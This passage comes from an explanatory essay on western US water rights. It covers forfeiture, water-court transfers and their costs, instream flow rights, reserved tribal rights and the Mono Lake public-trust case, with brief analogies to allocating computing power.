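Legislatures have responded by adding exceptions. Under Colorado's definitions as of autumn 2025, time does not count towards abandonment while a holder takes part in an approved conservation, land-fallowing or water-banking programme, enrols the land in a federal conservation scheme, or lends the water to the state for a river. In much of western Colorado, a 2013 law addresses the fourth row of the table by requiring courts, when they measure a right, to ignore reduced use under an approved programme for up to five years in any ten. The programmes in *37-92-305 C.R.S.* (2021) include leaving fields unplanted so that the state can meet its obligations to other states.

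Colorado changed the measurement rules again in 2015, so that once a court has measured a right and approved a new use, no later court may measure it again. A city that buys farm water can now conserve it without reducing the amount it could resell. But the protection begins only after the first change of use, so it does little for a farmer who has never sold.

Broader protection has been harder to pass. In 2020 Jeni Arndt, a Colorado legislator, proposed letting water-right holders in a state-approved programme conserve water for up to 20 years without risking the loss of their rights through abandonment. She cut the period to five years and then withdrew the bill after farm groups and others objected.

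Oregon went further in the 1990s and let a holder who uses only part of a right keep all of it, as long as the holder's equipment can carry the full amount and the holder is ready to use it. Krista Koehl argued in the same Lewis & Clark Law School journal issue as Neuman's study that this made rights less certain and weakened the requirement to use water well. Junior users build farms around the flow they see, so if a senior user who has taken 25 units for decades starts taking 40, the juniors may not have enough. Colorado's time limits and official programmes reduce that risk, because neighbours can find out which water is temporarily idle and for how long.

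### How often states take rights back

The risk of losing an unused right is real, but it varies. Colorado's 2010 abandonment list named more than 2,700 rights, and about 2,200 were declared abandoned after objections and court hearings. Most of those had belonged to farms and ranches. For the 2020 cycle, the Western Landowners Alliance's *Colorado water rights at risk* counted more than 4,000 rights proposed for abandonment. These counts include rights whose owners had stopped caring about them long ago, so they don't show how often an active farmer loses water.

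Yourek, Haller and colleagues (2024) published the first statewide study of forfeiture, *Does the "Use it or lose it" doctrine have teeth*. They examined rights in Washington whose owners had asked to change them, for example by moving the point of diversion or irrigating more land. The state checks for past non-use when it reviews such a request. These checks reduced about 10% of changed rights from 1967 to 1999 and 35% from 2001 to 2019. The researchers attribute the rise partly to new staff, who could process more applications, and partly to stricter court rulings and statutes.

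In central Washington after 2000, 30% of changed rights shrank, and those that did lost 36% on average. An owner who requested a change there could therefore expect to lose about a tenth of the right. The risk varied with the history of the right, and was lowest in central Washington because a court had recently confirmed many of the rights there, which left little time for five years of non-use to build up.

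These results are preliminary and cover only owners who applied for a change. An owner who never applies may escape review, however little water the farm uses. Enforcement of this kind therefore somewhat discourages owners from moving water to a new use, even though the rule is meant to free water for people who need it.

### When forfeiture does its job

Kevin Rein, Colorado's state engineer at the time of the 2020 list, defended abandonment mainly as a way to remove unused claims. In the earlier example of three farms, if the 1880 farm stops irrigating, a flow of 60 gives the other two farms 30 units each. If it starts again 40 years later with its old date, the 1905 farm drops to 20 and the 1950 farm gets nothing. Removing unused claims is most useful on a crowded river, where many people have come to rely on water that someone else could reclaim.

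Forfeiture also discourages hoarding when water is first claimed. Yoder (2024), in *Use it or Lose it*, models settlers who arrive in a valley one after another. A newcomer can file a junior claim or buy a senior one, and will pay extra for the senior right according to how much safer it is. If a unit of water is worth $100 a year, and drought would shut off a new claim in six years out of ten but an old one in only one, the old right is worth up to $50 more per unit each year. Early settlers who foresee this will claim more water and build more ditches than they need, to sell the surplus later.

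The threat of forfeiture makes that strategy risky. It also encourages people to pour unneeded water on their fields, especially when enforcement is strict. In Yoder's model, the gain from preventing speculation is largest while the valley is being settled and shrinks as later claims become too insecure to be worth hoarding. He sees the same pattern in western history, since states adopted forfeiture when the region was thinly settled and have been widening the exceptions now that most rivers are fully claimed.

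Colorado has not applied the rule to some of its oldest idle rights. The Water News Network's *Colorado's Oldest Water Rights get Extra Protection from State Engineer* reported that the state engineer kept hundreds of unused rights in western Colorado off the list in both 2010 and 2020. KUNC gives the cut-off as 1929, while Water Education Colorado gives it as 1922. The state hoped the rights might strengthen its position in a dispute over the Colorado River Compact, although Rein admitted he did not know how. Their old dates would make these rights especially disruptive if their owners began using them again.

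If compute rights followed the same pattern, a use requirement would do most to prevent hoarding in the first years, while developers were still claiming rights. Because chips become outdated quickly, the period of non-use allowed would need to be much shorter than Colorado's ten years. Some supercomputer centres already take back unused time. As with over-irrigation, a team afraid of losing its share could keep its chips busy with worthless jobs, and a rule that counted only chip-hours would treat those jobs as use.

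## How is a water right sold, and why are sales rare?

Forfeiture frees water for others only after years of disuse. A sale can transfer it sooner, and the holder gets paid for giving it up. The priority date passes to the buyer, so a city that buys a farm's 1880 right is entitled to its water before anyone with a later right.

A contract alone can transfer ownership of a water right, but it can't change how the water is used. As Womble and Hanemann explain in *Water Markets, Water Courts, and Transaction Costs in Colorado* (2020), every western state requires official approval when a buyer wants to use the water for a different purpose, in a different place or at a different time of year. In most states an agency decides first, but in Colorado the application goes to a special water court, where much of the argument concerns water that the seller took from the river but never consumed.

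### Why a farm can't sell all the water it takes

Suppose a farm diverts all 100 acre-feet of water that a river carries to its headgate each year. Its crops consume 60, and the other 40 run off the fields or seep through the soil back to the river, which gains no other water. A second farm downstream, with a newer right, irrigates with those 40. A city then buys the first farm's right and pipes the water out of the valley, so none of it returns to the river.

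| | Before the sale | City takes 100 | City takes 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken at the first farm's headgate | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Returns to the river | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaches the second farm | 40 | 0 | 40 |

If the city took all 100 acre-feet, the second farm would lose its whole supply, although its owner had sold nothing. So the first farm's owner can sell only 60 acre-feet, which leaves the second farm's supply unchanged.

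The same result holds for any farm. Let *Q* be the flow above the headgate, *D* the amount the farm diverts and *C* the amount it consumes. The farm returns *D* − *C*, so the flow below it is *Q* − *D* + (*D* − *C*), which equals *Q* − *C*. If a buyer takes an amount *T* and returns nothing, the flow below is *Q* − *T*. Downstream users are no worse off as long as *T* is no larger than *C*. *D* cancels out, which is why courts rely on consumptive use.

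Under the no-injury rule, a sale or change may not leave any other holder, senior or junior, with less water than before. Juniors get this protection, even though the system ranks seniors first, because the first farm's right never covered more than its own use, and the owner of the second farm planted fields relying on the river as the first farm left it.

Timing matters as well as quantity. The Colorado Judicial Branch's *Self-Represented Guide To Colorado Water Courts* (2024) defines injury as a loss of water "at the time, place and amount" to which a holder is entitled. The 40 acre-feet in the example may take months to seep back. If the second farm needs that water in September and the city lets it flow past in June, the farm's crop fails even though the annual total is the same. The city might have to store the water and release it later.

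A sale to someone downstream can also deprive other users of return flow. In *From H2O to CO2* (2008), the legal scholar Carol Rose imagines an upstream farmer, A, who sells to C, the last in line, with farmer B between them. C takes over A's early priority date. If B must now let A's whole diversion pass to C, B loses the water that used to drain back to the river from A's fields. Someone who fishes between A and C gets a longer stretch of flowing river without paying for it.

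Colorado requires much less of an owner who only moves a headgate, if there is no other diversion or incoming stream between the old site and the new one. The owner doesn't need a new measurement of the right.

### Through the water court

A contested change of use in Colorado goes roughly as follows:

1. The applicant, usually the buyer, files with the court for that river basin and names the new use, as the rules against speculation require. Notices appear in a monthly court bulletin and in local newspapers.
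2. Opponents have until the end of the second month after the month of filing. To argue injury, an opponent must own a water right that the change could harm.
3. A referee, an officer of the court who investigates applications, consults the state's engineer for the basin, who writes a report on any problems.
4. The applicant's experts reconstruct how the farm used its water, the opponents' experts challenge the result, and the two sides negotiate conditions. The referee normally has a year to help them settle and can extend this by six months.
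5. If they can't agree, the water judge holds a trial.
6. The judge issues a decree that sets out the new use, the quantity and the conditions. The losing side can appeal directly to the state Supreme Court, which has to hear the case.

The applicant has to prove past use. Under C.R.S. Section 37-92-305, the study of that use must cover a representative period that includes wet, dry and average years, and it can count only lawful use. This can shrink a right considerably. One water district claimed the water that a ditch had supplied to more than 700 acres. In 2006 the state Supreme Court allowed it the water for only about 344 acres, because the ditch's original 1882 decree was not intended to cover irrigation of the rest.

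A plan to move water to a new use can fail because records are missing. The Colorado Supreme Court upheld the rejection of a county's plan to take water that had irrigated a farm and use it to replace water that other users took out of turn. According to WSMT Law's *Colorado Supreme Court Applies Strict Burden of Proof of Historical Use*, the county had accurate delivery figures for 1973 to 2000 but none for the 22 years before that, and the court would not assume that the farm had taken its full share in those years. No neighbour had to prove harm, because the county had to show there would be none, and it could not do that without a reliable figure for past consumption.

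When a judge finds a risk of injury, the statute lets both sides propose conditions that would prevent it. The court can limit the months when the buyer takes water, or make the buyer give up part of the right. In the example, a decree might let the city take 60 acre-feet between May and September and set a schedule for replacing the late-season return flow. The city would also have to establish new plant cover on the dry fields and control the weeds.

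### What a sale costs

The court charges $469 to file for a change, but lawyers and hydrologists (experts on the movement of water) charge far more. To estimate how much, Womble and Hanemann surveyed 100 water professionals, nearly all lawyers or hydrologists, with an average of 26 years' experience. Respondents considered hypothetical sales that differed in size, seniority and river basin. They judged how likely each sale was to end in each of five ways, from an unopposed ruling to a Supreme Court appeal. Then they estimated the applicant's fees for one of those endings. The expected cost of a sale is the sum of the five endings' costs, each multiplied by its probability.

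Across the scenarios, the average estimate for lawyers' fees was about $57,000 if the case was simple and $143,000 if it was complex. Hydrologists added about $42,000 or $117,000. A simple case took just under two years and a complex one about three and a half. The expected fees varied greatly with place and size:

| Sale of a senior right | Expected fees | Fees per acre-foot of yearly consumption |
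|---|---|---|
| 100 acre-feet, least contested western basins | $79,000 | $787 |
| 100 acre-feet, South Platte basin | $221,000 | $2,208 |
| 40,000 acre-feet, South Platte basin | $806,000 | $20 |

The South Platte basin includes Denver and has over 70% of Colorado's population. Respondents estimated that a sale there had only about a 3% chance of going unopposed and a 24% chance of reaching trial. The size of the right also matters, because the law requires much the same investigation for a small right as for a large one.

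Womble and Hanemann then compared their projected fees with the prices in 523 sales from 2008 to 2018. The median price was $8,470 per acre-foot of yearly consumption, and buyers normally paid the fees in addition. In the median sale, the fees came to 47% of the price, and in about a quarter of sales they exceeded it. At the median price, the 60 acre-feet in the example would sell for about $508,000, and by a rough interpolation, approval in the South Platte basin would add around $200,000.

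These figures are experts' estimates rather than invoiced fees. The comparison could understate the burden of fees because it leaves out deals that never happened because the fees were too high. It could also overstate the burden, because buyers often collect several small rights and take them through court in a single case, which spreads the cost. That probably explains why someone bought 0.4 acre-feet when the projected fees were 57 times the price.

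Nearly all the respondents thought fees had risen faster than inflation. Many blamed growing competition for water. Better computer models have also raised fees, because they give opponents more to dispute. One hydrologist described calculations to five decimal places from data that might be off by 10% or 20%.

### How much water changes hands

Even in active markets, trade involves only a small share of the water. In *Water Markets in the Western United States*, Schwabe, Nemati and colleagues (2020) used a commercial database of deals from 2009 to 2018 and found that trades averaged about 4% of the water used in Arizona and about 2% in California and Texas. Most were leases, which return the water to its owner at the end of the term. In California, leases averaged about 1.1 million acre-feet a year and permanent sales only 29,000.

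The California percentage is based on a total of 61 million acre-feet, which counts water left in rivers and wetlands as use. Without that water, the traded share would be about 3%. Trading volumes can also vary widely from year to year. Arizona's trades in 2018 came to more than 375,000 acre-feet, about two and a half times the state's ten-year average.

Trade can be low even when few good deals are missed, because water is heavy and expensive to move. In *Transaction Costs in Water Markets*, Hagerty used the past behaviour of California's water districts to separate what they would pay for water from what it cost them to trade. He then simulated a market without those trading costs. The gain was worth 1% to 3% of the state's yearly spending on water, and transport costs kept it from being larger. The real gain might be smaller, because the simulation assumed that canals could carry any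 amount of water.

### Where trade is cheap

Trading is much easier when nobody downstream has a claim to the return flow, the water that runs back to the river after use. The Colorado–Big Thompson Project carries water from the Colorado River through the mountains to farms and cities in northeastern Colorado. State law treats imported water as fully consumed in the valley it came from, and the importer also owns the return flow. The no-injury rule therefore doesn't apply when project users trade with one another. They hold identical contracts, and only the local water district has to approve a sale. A permanent trade takes four to six weeks, and users can arrange a trade for one season online or by postcard.

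Economists often treat this project as a model, but Womble and Hanemann doubt that other places could easily copy it, because its water arrives through a tunnel, unlike that of most rivers. They also note that trade in ordinary rights in the South Platte basin alone exceeds trade in the project's water, in volume and in number of deals. High fees discourage small sales of ordinary rights, but cities still find large ones worthwhile.

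Irrigators in Australia's Murray–Darling Basin also trade their proportional shares readily. They can sell a share outright or sell only the water credited to it that season. Their entitlements are generally measured by the water taken from the river, and officials don't normally study each seller's return flow before approving a trade. That saves time and money, but if the buyer returns less water than the seller did, less is left for other users or the river.

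### Blocked sales and dry farm towns

Supporters of water markets complain that reviews like Colorado's stop useful trades. *The Data Center Water Panic Has a Better Answer* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, applies this argument to data centres, which mostly get cooling water from city utilities at prices that don't reflect scarcity. It proposes that data centres buy rights from willing sellers and that states approve the sales faster. Farms use about 85% of the water in the West. The article cites an estimate that a drop of nine percentage points in their consumption would free about as much water as all homes, businesses and industry use now.

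The no-injury rule makes such trades harder than they need to be because it forbids any harm to other rights holders, however large the benefit of the sale. In one Colorado case, the rule reportedly protected a holder from a loss of less than a cup of water that would have occurred more than five years later. A law that let buyers compensate their neighbours for small losses would allow more sales.

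But someone would still have to measure the losses, which experts already charge for. Hagerty's estimate also suggests that cheaper trade would bring useful but modest gains, at least in California. In a companion paper, *Legal change and water market transaction costs in Colorado* (2020), Womble and Hanemann found that some legal reforms would probably lower costs with less risk to third parties, while others would not. When the researchers asked about the benefits of the court system, respondents most often mentioned impartial judges and the chance for neighbours to defend their rights.

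Other critics worry about the places that water leaves. Most of the water traded in Colorado between 1987 and 2005 went from farms to cities. In Crowley County, in southeastern Colorado, most of the irrigated land went dry after growing cities bought its water in the 1970s and 1980s. The no-injury rule doesn't protect shopkeepers, farm workers or schools in such a county, because they don't own water rights. Colorado is also the only western state whose officials don't consider the public interest when they review a transfer.

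Defenders of these sales can reply that the farmers sold willingly and that Colorado now makes some buyers pay for part of the damage. When a buyer removes a large amount of water from a county, a court can order the buyer to replace the county's lost property-tax revenue, normally for 30 years. But the payments don't cover lost wages or trade, and buyers are exempt if they move the water less than 20 miles or owned the right before August 2003. Leasing may do more to keep farms in business. In Colorado's two busiest basins, a farmer can get a special water right that allows leasing up to half the water if the rest stays in farming.

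Sales can help or harm rivers. A sale to a downstream user, as in Rose's example, leaves more water in the channel between the two headgates. A sale to someone upstream dries out the stretch in between, and only someone who holds a right there has grounds to claim injury. High fees can also hurt rivers, since environmental groups often want to buy small amounts of water, which cost the most per acre-foot to transfer.

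### Lessons for emissions trading

Rose published her article in the *Arizona Law Review* when many governments were considering markets in greenhouse gases. In a cap-and-trade scheme, a regulator limits total emissions, divides the limit into allowances and lets polluters trade them. Rose argues that American water law had already tried both limits and trading, but separately. Riparian law in the East kept most of the water in the stream and forbade owners to sell it elsewhere. Prior appropriation allowed trade, but at first it let users take all the water in a river.

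The eastern limit had powerful supporters in mill owners, who needed flowing water to drive their machines. In the West, the people who most wanted water left in the rivers were Native American fishing communities, and settlers ignored them. Rose concludes that a cap on emissions also needs supporters strong enough to defend it. A cap can also fail if its coverage has gaps. For many years, western states policed streams but let people pump freely from the groundwater that feeds them. She compares this with the climate agreement of the time, the Kyoto Protocol, which set no binding limits for the United States or China.

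Rose's main warning is about what a tradable right measures. Water rights specify the amount diverted because it is easy to measure at a headgate, although neighbours care about the amount consumed. America's sulphur dioxide market counts emissions, although the damage from acid rain depends on where the wind carries them. A regulator can define such rights more exactly, attach conditions to each trade, tolerate some harm to outsiders or give up on trade. Exact definitions leave each seller with fewer possible buyers, and conditions take time to negotiate. She thinks western water law has relied so heavily on conditions that rights holders often don't trade.

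Carbon dioxide seems easier to trade, since a tonne has the same effect wherever it enters the air. But trading becomes harder if a polluter can offset emissions with cuts in methane, which are harder to measure, or by planting trees, which in cold regions may absorb enough heat to cancel some of the benefit. A chip-hour has no return flow, so a sale of compute rights would not deprive a neighbour in the way the city's pipeline could. But chip-hours are also an imperfect measure if a regulator is mainly concerned with the kind of work the chips do.

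Rose also recommends building institutions to handle trading. Farmers trade actively inside western irrigation districts, where members know one another and have ways to settle disputes. Large bodies can also trade with each other, as San Diego and the Imperial Irrigation District planned to do, partly because officials can estimate large quantities more reliably than small ones. The Colorado survey, published twelve years later, also found an advantage in size. In the South Platte basin, expected fees per acre-foot are about 99% lower for a sale of 40,000 acre-feet than for a sale of 100, though mainly because a large sale spreads the cost of one court case over more water.

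## How has water been reserved for rivers and public purposes?

For most of the doctrine's history, no one could buy a water right and leave the water in the river, because courts required an appropriator to take water out. This requirement was useful because a ditch showed the neighbours that someone was claiming water, and its size limited the claim. But an angler or a town that wanted a creek to keep flowing could not claim the flow.

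Buying a farmer's water right did not secure the water for the river. Suppose a fishing club had bought the 1880 right to 40 units on the stream with three farms, then shut the headgate. The club had no accepted use for the water, so it could not make a call, and the two newer farms upstream could take the water it had hoped to leave in the stream. After enough years, a court could declare the right abandoned.

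Governments have since found four ways to keep water in rivers or hold it for a public purpose. They can create a new right for the river, buy an existing one, reserve water when they set aside public or tribal land, or keep the power to revise rights they have granted.

### New rights for rivers

In 1973 Colorado's legislature expanded the definition of beneficial use to include water that stays in a stream. A right to this water is called an instream flow right. *Municipal Partnerships for Instream Flow on Colorado’s Front Range* explains that the right covers a specified stretch of stream and requires no diversion. Only the Colorado Water Conservation Board, a state agency, can hold one, and it must find that the water is necessary to preserve or improve the natural environment "to a reasonable degree".

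According to *The Legal Evolution of Colorado's Instream Flow Program*, irrigators saw instream flow laws as a threat to their freedom to use and sell water, and Colorado had spent decades trying to minimise what it let flow to the states downstream. The bill passed thanks to a "somewhat unholy alliance" between environmental groups and the water board, whose director wanted the law partly to supplement an agreement about a federal project that moves water out of the Fryingpan valley. Tunnels carry about 40% of the flow of the upper Fryingpan and Roaring Fork rivers to the Front Range, the populous strip east of the Rockies that includes Denver, according to Aspen Journalism's *State of Colorado’s instream flow program is lauded, challenged*.

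The Colorado River District, a public body that represents western Colorado in water matters, challenged the law in court in 1975, as described in Coyote Gulch's *Colorado’s Instream Flow Program* (2014). The district argued that the state constitution recognised only rights to divert water. Opponents also objected to the powers the law delegated to the board and to its effect on the priority system, as Bassi, Schneider and White discuss in their legal history of the programme. Colorado's Supreme Court upheld the law in 1979.

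The board now holds rights on nearly 1,700 stream segments totaling more than 9,700 miles, according to *Colorado’s Instream Flow Program* (Kelly, 2026). A fact sheet from Water Education Colorado puts this at 24% of the state's year-round streams. The mileage overstates the protection, because each new right ranks behind older ones. On Black Hollow Creek, an example in the Colorado Water Plan's *Instream Flow and Natural Lake Level Examples* (2015), the board claimed 2.2 cubic feet per second for the summer months along about 5.5 miles of stream. That right dates from 2010, so it ranks behind every farm and city that claimed water in the preceding century and a half. In 1981 the legislature also placed instream rights behind existing uses that no court had recorded.

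Even a junior right ranks ahead of anyone who applies later, and the no-injury rule lets the board object when a senior holder wants to move a diversion in a way that would dry up the protected stretch. The right can therefore preserve the stream roughly as it was when the board filed, but it cannot restore water that others were already taking.

A stretch of river above the farms carries their water on its way down, whether or not the board holds a right there, but a stretch below them gets only what they leave. The programme is weakest on the most heavily used rivers. Most of the board's rights are in the mountains, and Klaeser found very few in eastern Colorado, probably because farmers had claimed almost all the water there by the early 1900s.

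### Buying an old right

To get an earlier priority date, the Colorado Water Conservation Board has to acquire an older right and ask the water court to change its use. Colorado also allows temporary loans of water to a river, which were at first only for drought emergencies. The legislature later allowed them in other years, for up to three years in any ten, and has since loosened the conditions further. The board depended on donations for a long time, until the legislature created a fund for purchases. Acquisitions remain rare, at a little over 35 transactions, and the board's *Tabulation of Instream Flow Water Rights* (2015) shows that most of its rights are its own new claims.

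The largest acquisition it has attempted concerns the water rights of the Shoshone hydroelectric plant, which has stood on the Colorado River in Glenwood Canyon for more than a century. The application, published by the Division 5 Water Court (2025), describes one right to take 1,250 cubic feet per second, with a 1905 priority date, and another to take 158, with a 1940 date. The water runs through a tunnel to the turbines and rejoins the river about 2.4 miles downstream.

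The plant consumes no water, so everyone downstream benefits from its priority. The water it calls for spins the turbines and then flows on to farms, towns and endangered fish. About 12,160 water rights lie upstream, and 87% of them are junior to the 1905 right, according to Water Education Colorado's *Fight For The Right*. One of the junior users is Aurora, a city near Denver that brings about 25,000 acre-feet a year through the mountains. A full call shuts off nearly all of that, one of the city's water managers told The Colorado Sun (2025).

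The plant is old and has a history of maintenance problems. If it closed for good, the call would end, and cities upstream could take more water. To prevent this, the Colorado River District, which once fought the instream flow law, agreed to buy both rights for $99 million from a subsidiary of the energy company Xcel. The subsidiary would lease them back for as long as it generates power. Whenever the plant isn't using the water, the state board would use the rights to keep it in the river. The application covers only the 2.4 miles between the dam and the turbines' outlets, but users further downstream would continue to receive the flow they are used to.

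The sale needs funding, a decree from the water court, and approval from both the state's utilities commission and the state board. The board approved it unanimously in November 2025, after two hearings totaling about twenty hours. At the second hearing, board members edited the agreement on a screen in front of the audience.

Most of the argument was about who would control the call. Denver, Aurora, Colorado Springs and Northern Water, a large regional supplier, wanted the state to have the final say in any disagreement with the River District. Aurora feared that the district could veto its requests for emergency relief. Officials from western Colorado threatened to withdraw their money unless the district shared control, and the board sided with them. The University of Colorado's *The Shoshone Instream Flow Acquisition* (2025) describes two concessions to the other side. Any affected water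 user can ask the board and the district to reduce a call, and Denver keeps a 2007 arrangement that lets it move ahead of Shoshone in a defined drought. The right may therefore deliver less in some years when the river is lowest.

The water court has a harder question to settle because consumptive use, the usual measure of a right in such cases, is zero at Shoshone. The value of these rights is in the call, so the court must determine how often the plant called for water, and how much.

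The Colorado River District's *Rebuttal Statement* (2025) gives a preliminary estimate of past use of about 844,000 acre-feet a year. Using both rights at their full rate all year would take slightly more than a million. Opponents warned that the deal would create a "super water right" of the larger size, and the district replied that the court's finding on past use would limit the right. Colorado Springs Utilities' *Rebuttal Prehearing Statement* (2025) supports converting the past use of the 1905 right but argues that the district's estimate is too high and would expand the 1940 right. Save the World's Rivers, an environmental group, wants the full million for the river and doubts that past use should be the limit when the water stays in the stream.

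Sixty-three parties filed statements of opposition, according to Aspen Journalism's *Cities, water providers across the state want seat at the table*. At least 23 of them support the deal, but Colorado's procedure calls anyone who joins a case an opposer.

If the court gets the number right, upstream cities will keep the water they have now but lose the extra water they could have expected when the plant closed. If the number is too high, the river will gain water that the cities lose, and if it is too low, the cities will gain water that downstream users lose.

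Taxpayers are covering most of the price. Western Colorado's local governments, water suppliers and other partners, including the Colorado River District, promised about $37.3 million, and the state added $20 million. The federal government offered $40 million in January 2025, froze it under the new administration, and released it in May 2026, according to the district's *Department of Interior releases $40 million award for the Shoshone Water Rights* (2026). By August, Garfield County (2026) put the remaining gap at $1.7 million.

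The sale had not closed as of November, according to a Mesa County statement republished in Coyote Gulch's *Why Shoshone water rights matter to Mesa County* (2026). The utilities commission had not yet approved it, and the trial was set for July 2028. At $99 million for 844,000 acre-feet, the buyers would pay about $117 per acre-foot of yearly flow, while the median price for water that a buyer may consume was $8,470. The two figures measure different things, but a right to water that must return to the river can be expected to sell for much less.

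### Water reserved with the land

The federal government can hold senior rights without buying them. The Fort Belknap Reservation in Montana dates from an 1888 agreement that left its tribes a small part of their former land. The agreement did not mention water. Settlers upstream then built dams and ditches on the Milk River that left the reservation short of water. They argued that they had put the water to use first.

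In *Winters v. United States* (1908), the US Supreme Court ruled against the settlers, with one justice dissenting. The reservation was meant to let its people support themselves by farming, and the land was too dry to farm without irrigation. The court therefore concluded that the agreement had reserved water as well as land.

A reserved right of this kind has a priority date like other water rights, but several of the usual rules do not apply to it. Its date is the date of the reservation, even if nobody there used any water until decades later. The holder need not build a ditch to obtain it and does not lose it through non-use. Rights older than the reservation still come first. For fishing and other practices that a tribe followed before the reservation existed, the date can be earlier than the reservation itself. In *United States v. Adair* (1983), a federal appeals court dated the Klamath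 Tribes' right to water for hunting and fishing from "time immemorial". The right let the tribes prevent others from drawing streams below a protected level, so it is an instream right with the earliest possible priority date.

*Winters* did not define how much water a reservation could claim. In *Arizona v. California* (1963), the Supreme Court considered five reservations along the lower Colorado River and awarded them enough water to irrigate all their land that could practicably be farmed, about 900,000 acre-feet of diversions a year. The court chose this measure over one based on population because nobody could predict how many people would live there. Each reservation's water counts against its state's share of the river, which leaves less for other users in that state.

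The same rule covers land that the government sets aside for other purposes. In 1952 President Truman added Devils Hole, a flooded cavern in Nevada, to a national monument. A rare fish, the Devils Hole pupfish, lives in its pool and spawns on a shallow rock shelf. In 1968 the Cappaerts, a ranching family, began pumping groundwater nearby, and the pool started to drop. In *Cappaert v. United States* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld limits on the pumping. The monument's right was 16 years older than the pumping, but it covered only enough water to keep the pool at the level the fish needed.

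Two years later, in *United States v. New Mexico* (1978), the court read the purpose of a reservation more narrowly. It held that Congress had created national forests to supply timber and secure favourable water flows, so the government had no reserved right to keep water in the Rio Mimbres for fish or recreation in the Gila National Forest. The wording of a reservation's original purpose can therefore matter as much as its date.

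These rights look strong on paper, but using the water also takes infrastructure such as canals. After *Winters*, Congress provided $25,000 to extend irrigation at Fort Belknap, yet for decades the government largely ignored reserved rights elsewhere while it helped settlers develop the same rivers. According to the University of Colorado article, many Native nations still cannot meaningfully benefit from their rights to Colorado River water. In *Arizona v. Navajo Nation* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that an 1868 treaty did not require the government to take active steps to secure water for the Navajo reservation.

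A tribe without canals could earn money by leasing its water, but leasing it for use off the reservation generally requires permission from Congress. The Colorado River Indian Tribes, which hold rights under *Arizona v. California*, received that permission only in January 2023. Although they hold Arizona's largest and most senior right, they complained in August 2026 that federal officials had left them out of the final talks on the shortage plan, according to *Colorado River tribes say feds left them out of final shortage talks* (Krol, 2026).

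While a community leaves its water unused, other people use it without paying. Protection from forfeiture is essential for a community that had no means of building ditches in 1888, but it also lets neighbours come to rely on the unused water, a reliance that forfeiture is meant to prevent. Courts and negotiated settlements reduce the uncertainty by fixing the quantity of water, but such cases can take decades.

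### Mono Lake and the public trust

Mono Lake is a salt lake east of the Sierra Nevada in California. In 1940 the state gave Los Angeles permits to take the entire flow of four of the five streams that fed it. State officials regretted the damage this would do to the area but believed the law gave them no power to refuse. After the city finished a second aqueduct in 1970, it took about 83,000 acre-feet a year. The lake eventually fell by more than 40 feet and lost about a third of its surface area. The water became saltier, which harmed the brine shrimp that birds feed on, and coyotes could walk to an island where gulls nested.

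The National Audubon Society and other groups sued in 1979. They relied on the public trust, an old doctrine under which the state holds navigable waters on behalf of the public. The doctrine originally protected navigation, commerce and fishing, and California's courts had extended it to recreation and ecology. Los Angeles answered that it held valid permits.

In *National Audubon Society v. Superior Court* (1983), the California Supreme Court held that both bodies of law applied. The state may let a city take water even if this harms a lake, because people need water. But it must consider the harm and avoid it where feasible. It can also reconsider an old right in light of new knowledge or needs, because nobody acquires a permanent right to damage what the trust protects. The court left open how much water the lake should get and sent that question back, which nobody had yet weighed.

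The answer came eleven years later. Meanwhile, under a separate law that requires dam owners to look after the fish downstream, anglers won orders that kept some water in the feeder streams. In 1994, after more than 40 days of hearings, the state water board ordered Los Angeles to let the lake rise to 6,392 feet above sea level, still about 25 feet below its 1941 level. While the lake was recovering, the city could take at most 16,000 acre-feet in most years, about a fifth of what it had taken before. State and federal money helped the city replace some of the lost water through conservation and recycling.

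The board expected the lake to reach the target in about 20 years. After 30 years, it was still roughly eight feet short. Even so, the lake is much higher than it would have been if the city had kept diverting water at the old rate, and the feeder streams flow again.

Critics argue that the decision makes every water right in California provisional. Los Angeles had built aqueducts relying on permits that the state granted knowing the consequences. If a later court can reconsider such permits, a senior right protects its owner from other water users but not from the state, and people may invest less. Leonard and Libecap's finding that secure priority encouraged irrigation gives this concern some support. Critics also cite the constitutional rule that the government must pay when it takes private property.

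Defenders reply that the trust predates the permits, so the city never owned the right to dry up the lake and the state took nothing from the city. The dispute is therefore about what the permit holder owned in the first place. Ayres (2022) argues in *State Water Ownership and the Future of Groundwater Management* that if courts deny that states can own their groundwater, landowners will more easily win compensation for limits on pumping, and states will hesitate to impose such limits.

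Other states have been wary of California's approach. In a similar case about the shrinking Walker Lake in 2020, Nevada's Supreme Court agreed that the public trust applies to water rights, but refused to let the state use it to reallocate rights that courts had already settled. The judges put certainty first, and people who wanted more water in the lake had to keep buying it from farmers.

### Reliability, cost and who loses

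The stream with three farms shows how much the date matters. The farms have rights to 40 units (1880), 30 units (1905) and 50 units (1950). Suppose a stretch below all three needs 20 units for fish. The table shows how much water reaches that stretch under strict priority.

| Flow | New instream right | Half of the 1880 right, bought | Reserved right dated 1870 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
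| 60 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 35 | 0 | 17.5 | 20 |

The new right yields no water until the flow exceeds 120, when all the farms have their full supply. The purchased right nearly always delivers, and only the farm that accepted payment gives up water. The reserved right delivers at all three flows, but a different farm loses water each time, without compensation. At a flow of 100, the 20 units come from the 1950 farm. At 60, they come from the 1905 farm, which is left with nothing, and at 35 they come from the 1880 farm.

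A state that revises existing rights could produce any of these results, since officials decide how much water the river gets and whose rights to cut. At Mono Lake, one large user was responsible for the damage, so it was easy to decide whose rights to cut. On a river with thousands of diverters, officials would first have to decide how to divide the cut among them, and each diverter would have a reason to contest it.

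These methods also impose burdens at different times. Claiming a new right costs the state little, and the losses fall mostly on future applicants. A reservation costs the government little when it sets the land aside, but neighbours may suffer heavy losses generations later if nobody has measured the right or warned them about it. Revising existing rights spares the public from having to buy them, but the Mono Lake case took 15 years of litigation and hearings and left Los Angeles looking for other water.

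Buying water rights costs the most up front and requires a willing seller and a water court's approval. The Shoshone purchase has attracted unusually broad support, and even the cities that object to its terms accept the aim of preserving the river's historical flow. But the price is high because the purchase came so late. If Colorado had allowed instream rights in 1901, the state could have claimed the flow through Glenwood Canyon ahead of the power plant for little more than the cost of filing.

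## How is scarce computing power shared out today?

Google allocates its chips through an internal market that resets prices about every minute. The US government awards time on its supercomputers by the year and takes some of it back from projects that fall behind. Most other users rent chips under private contracts, and in 2026 several exchanges were competing to offer those renters protection against price changes.

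### Google's internal market

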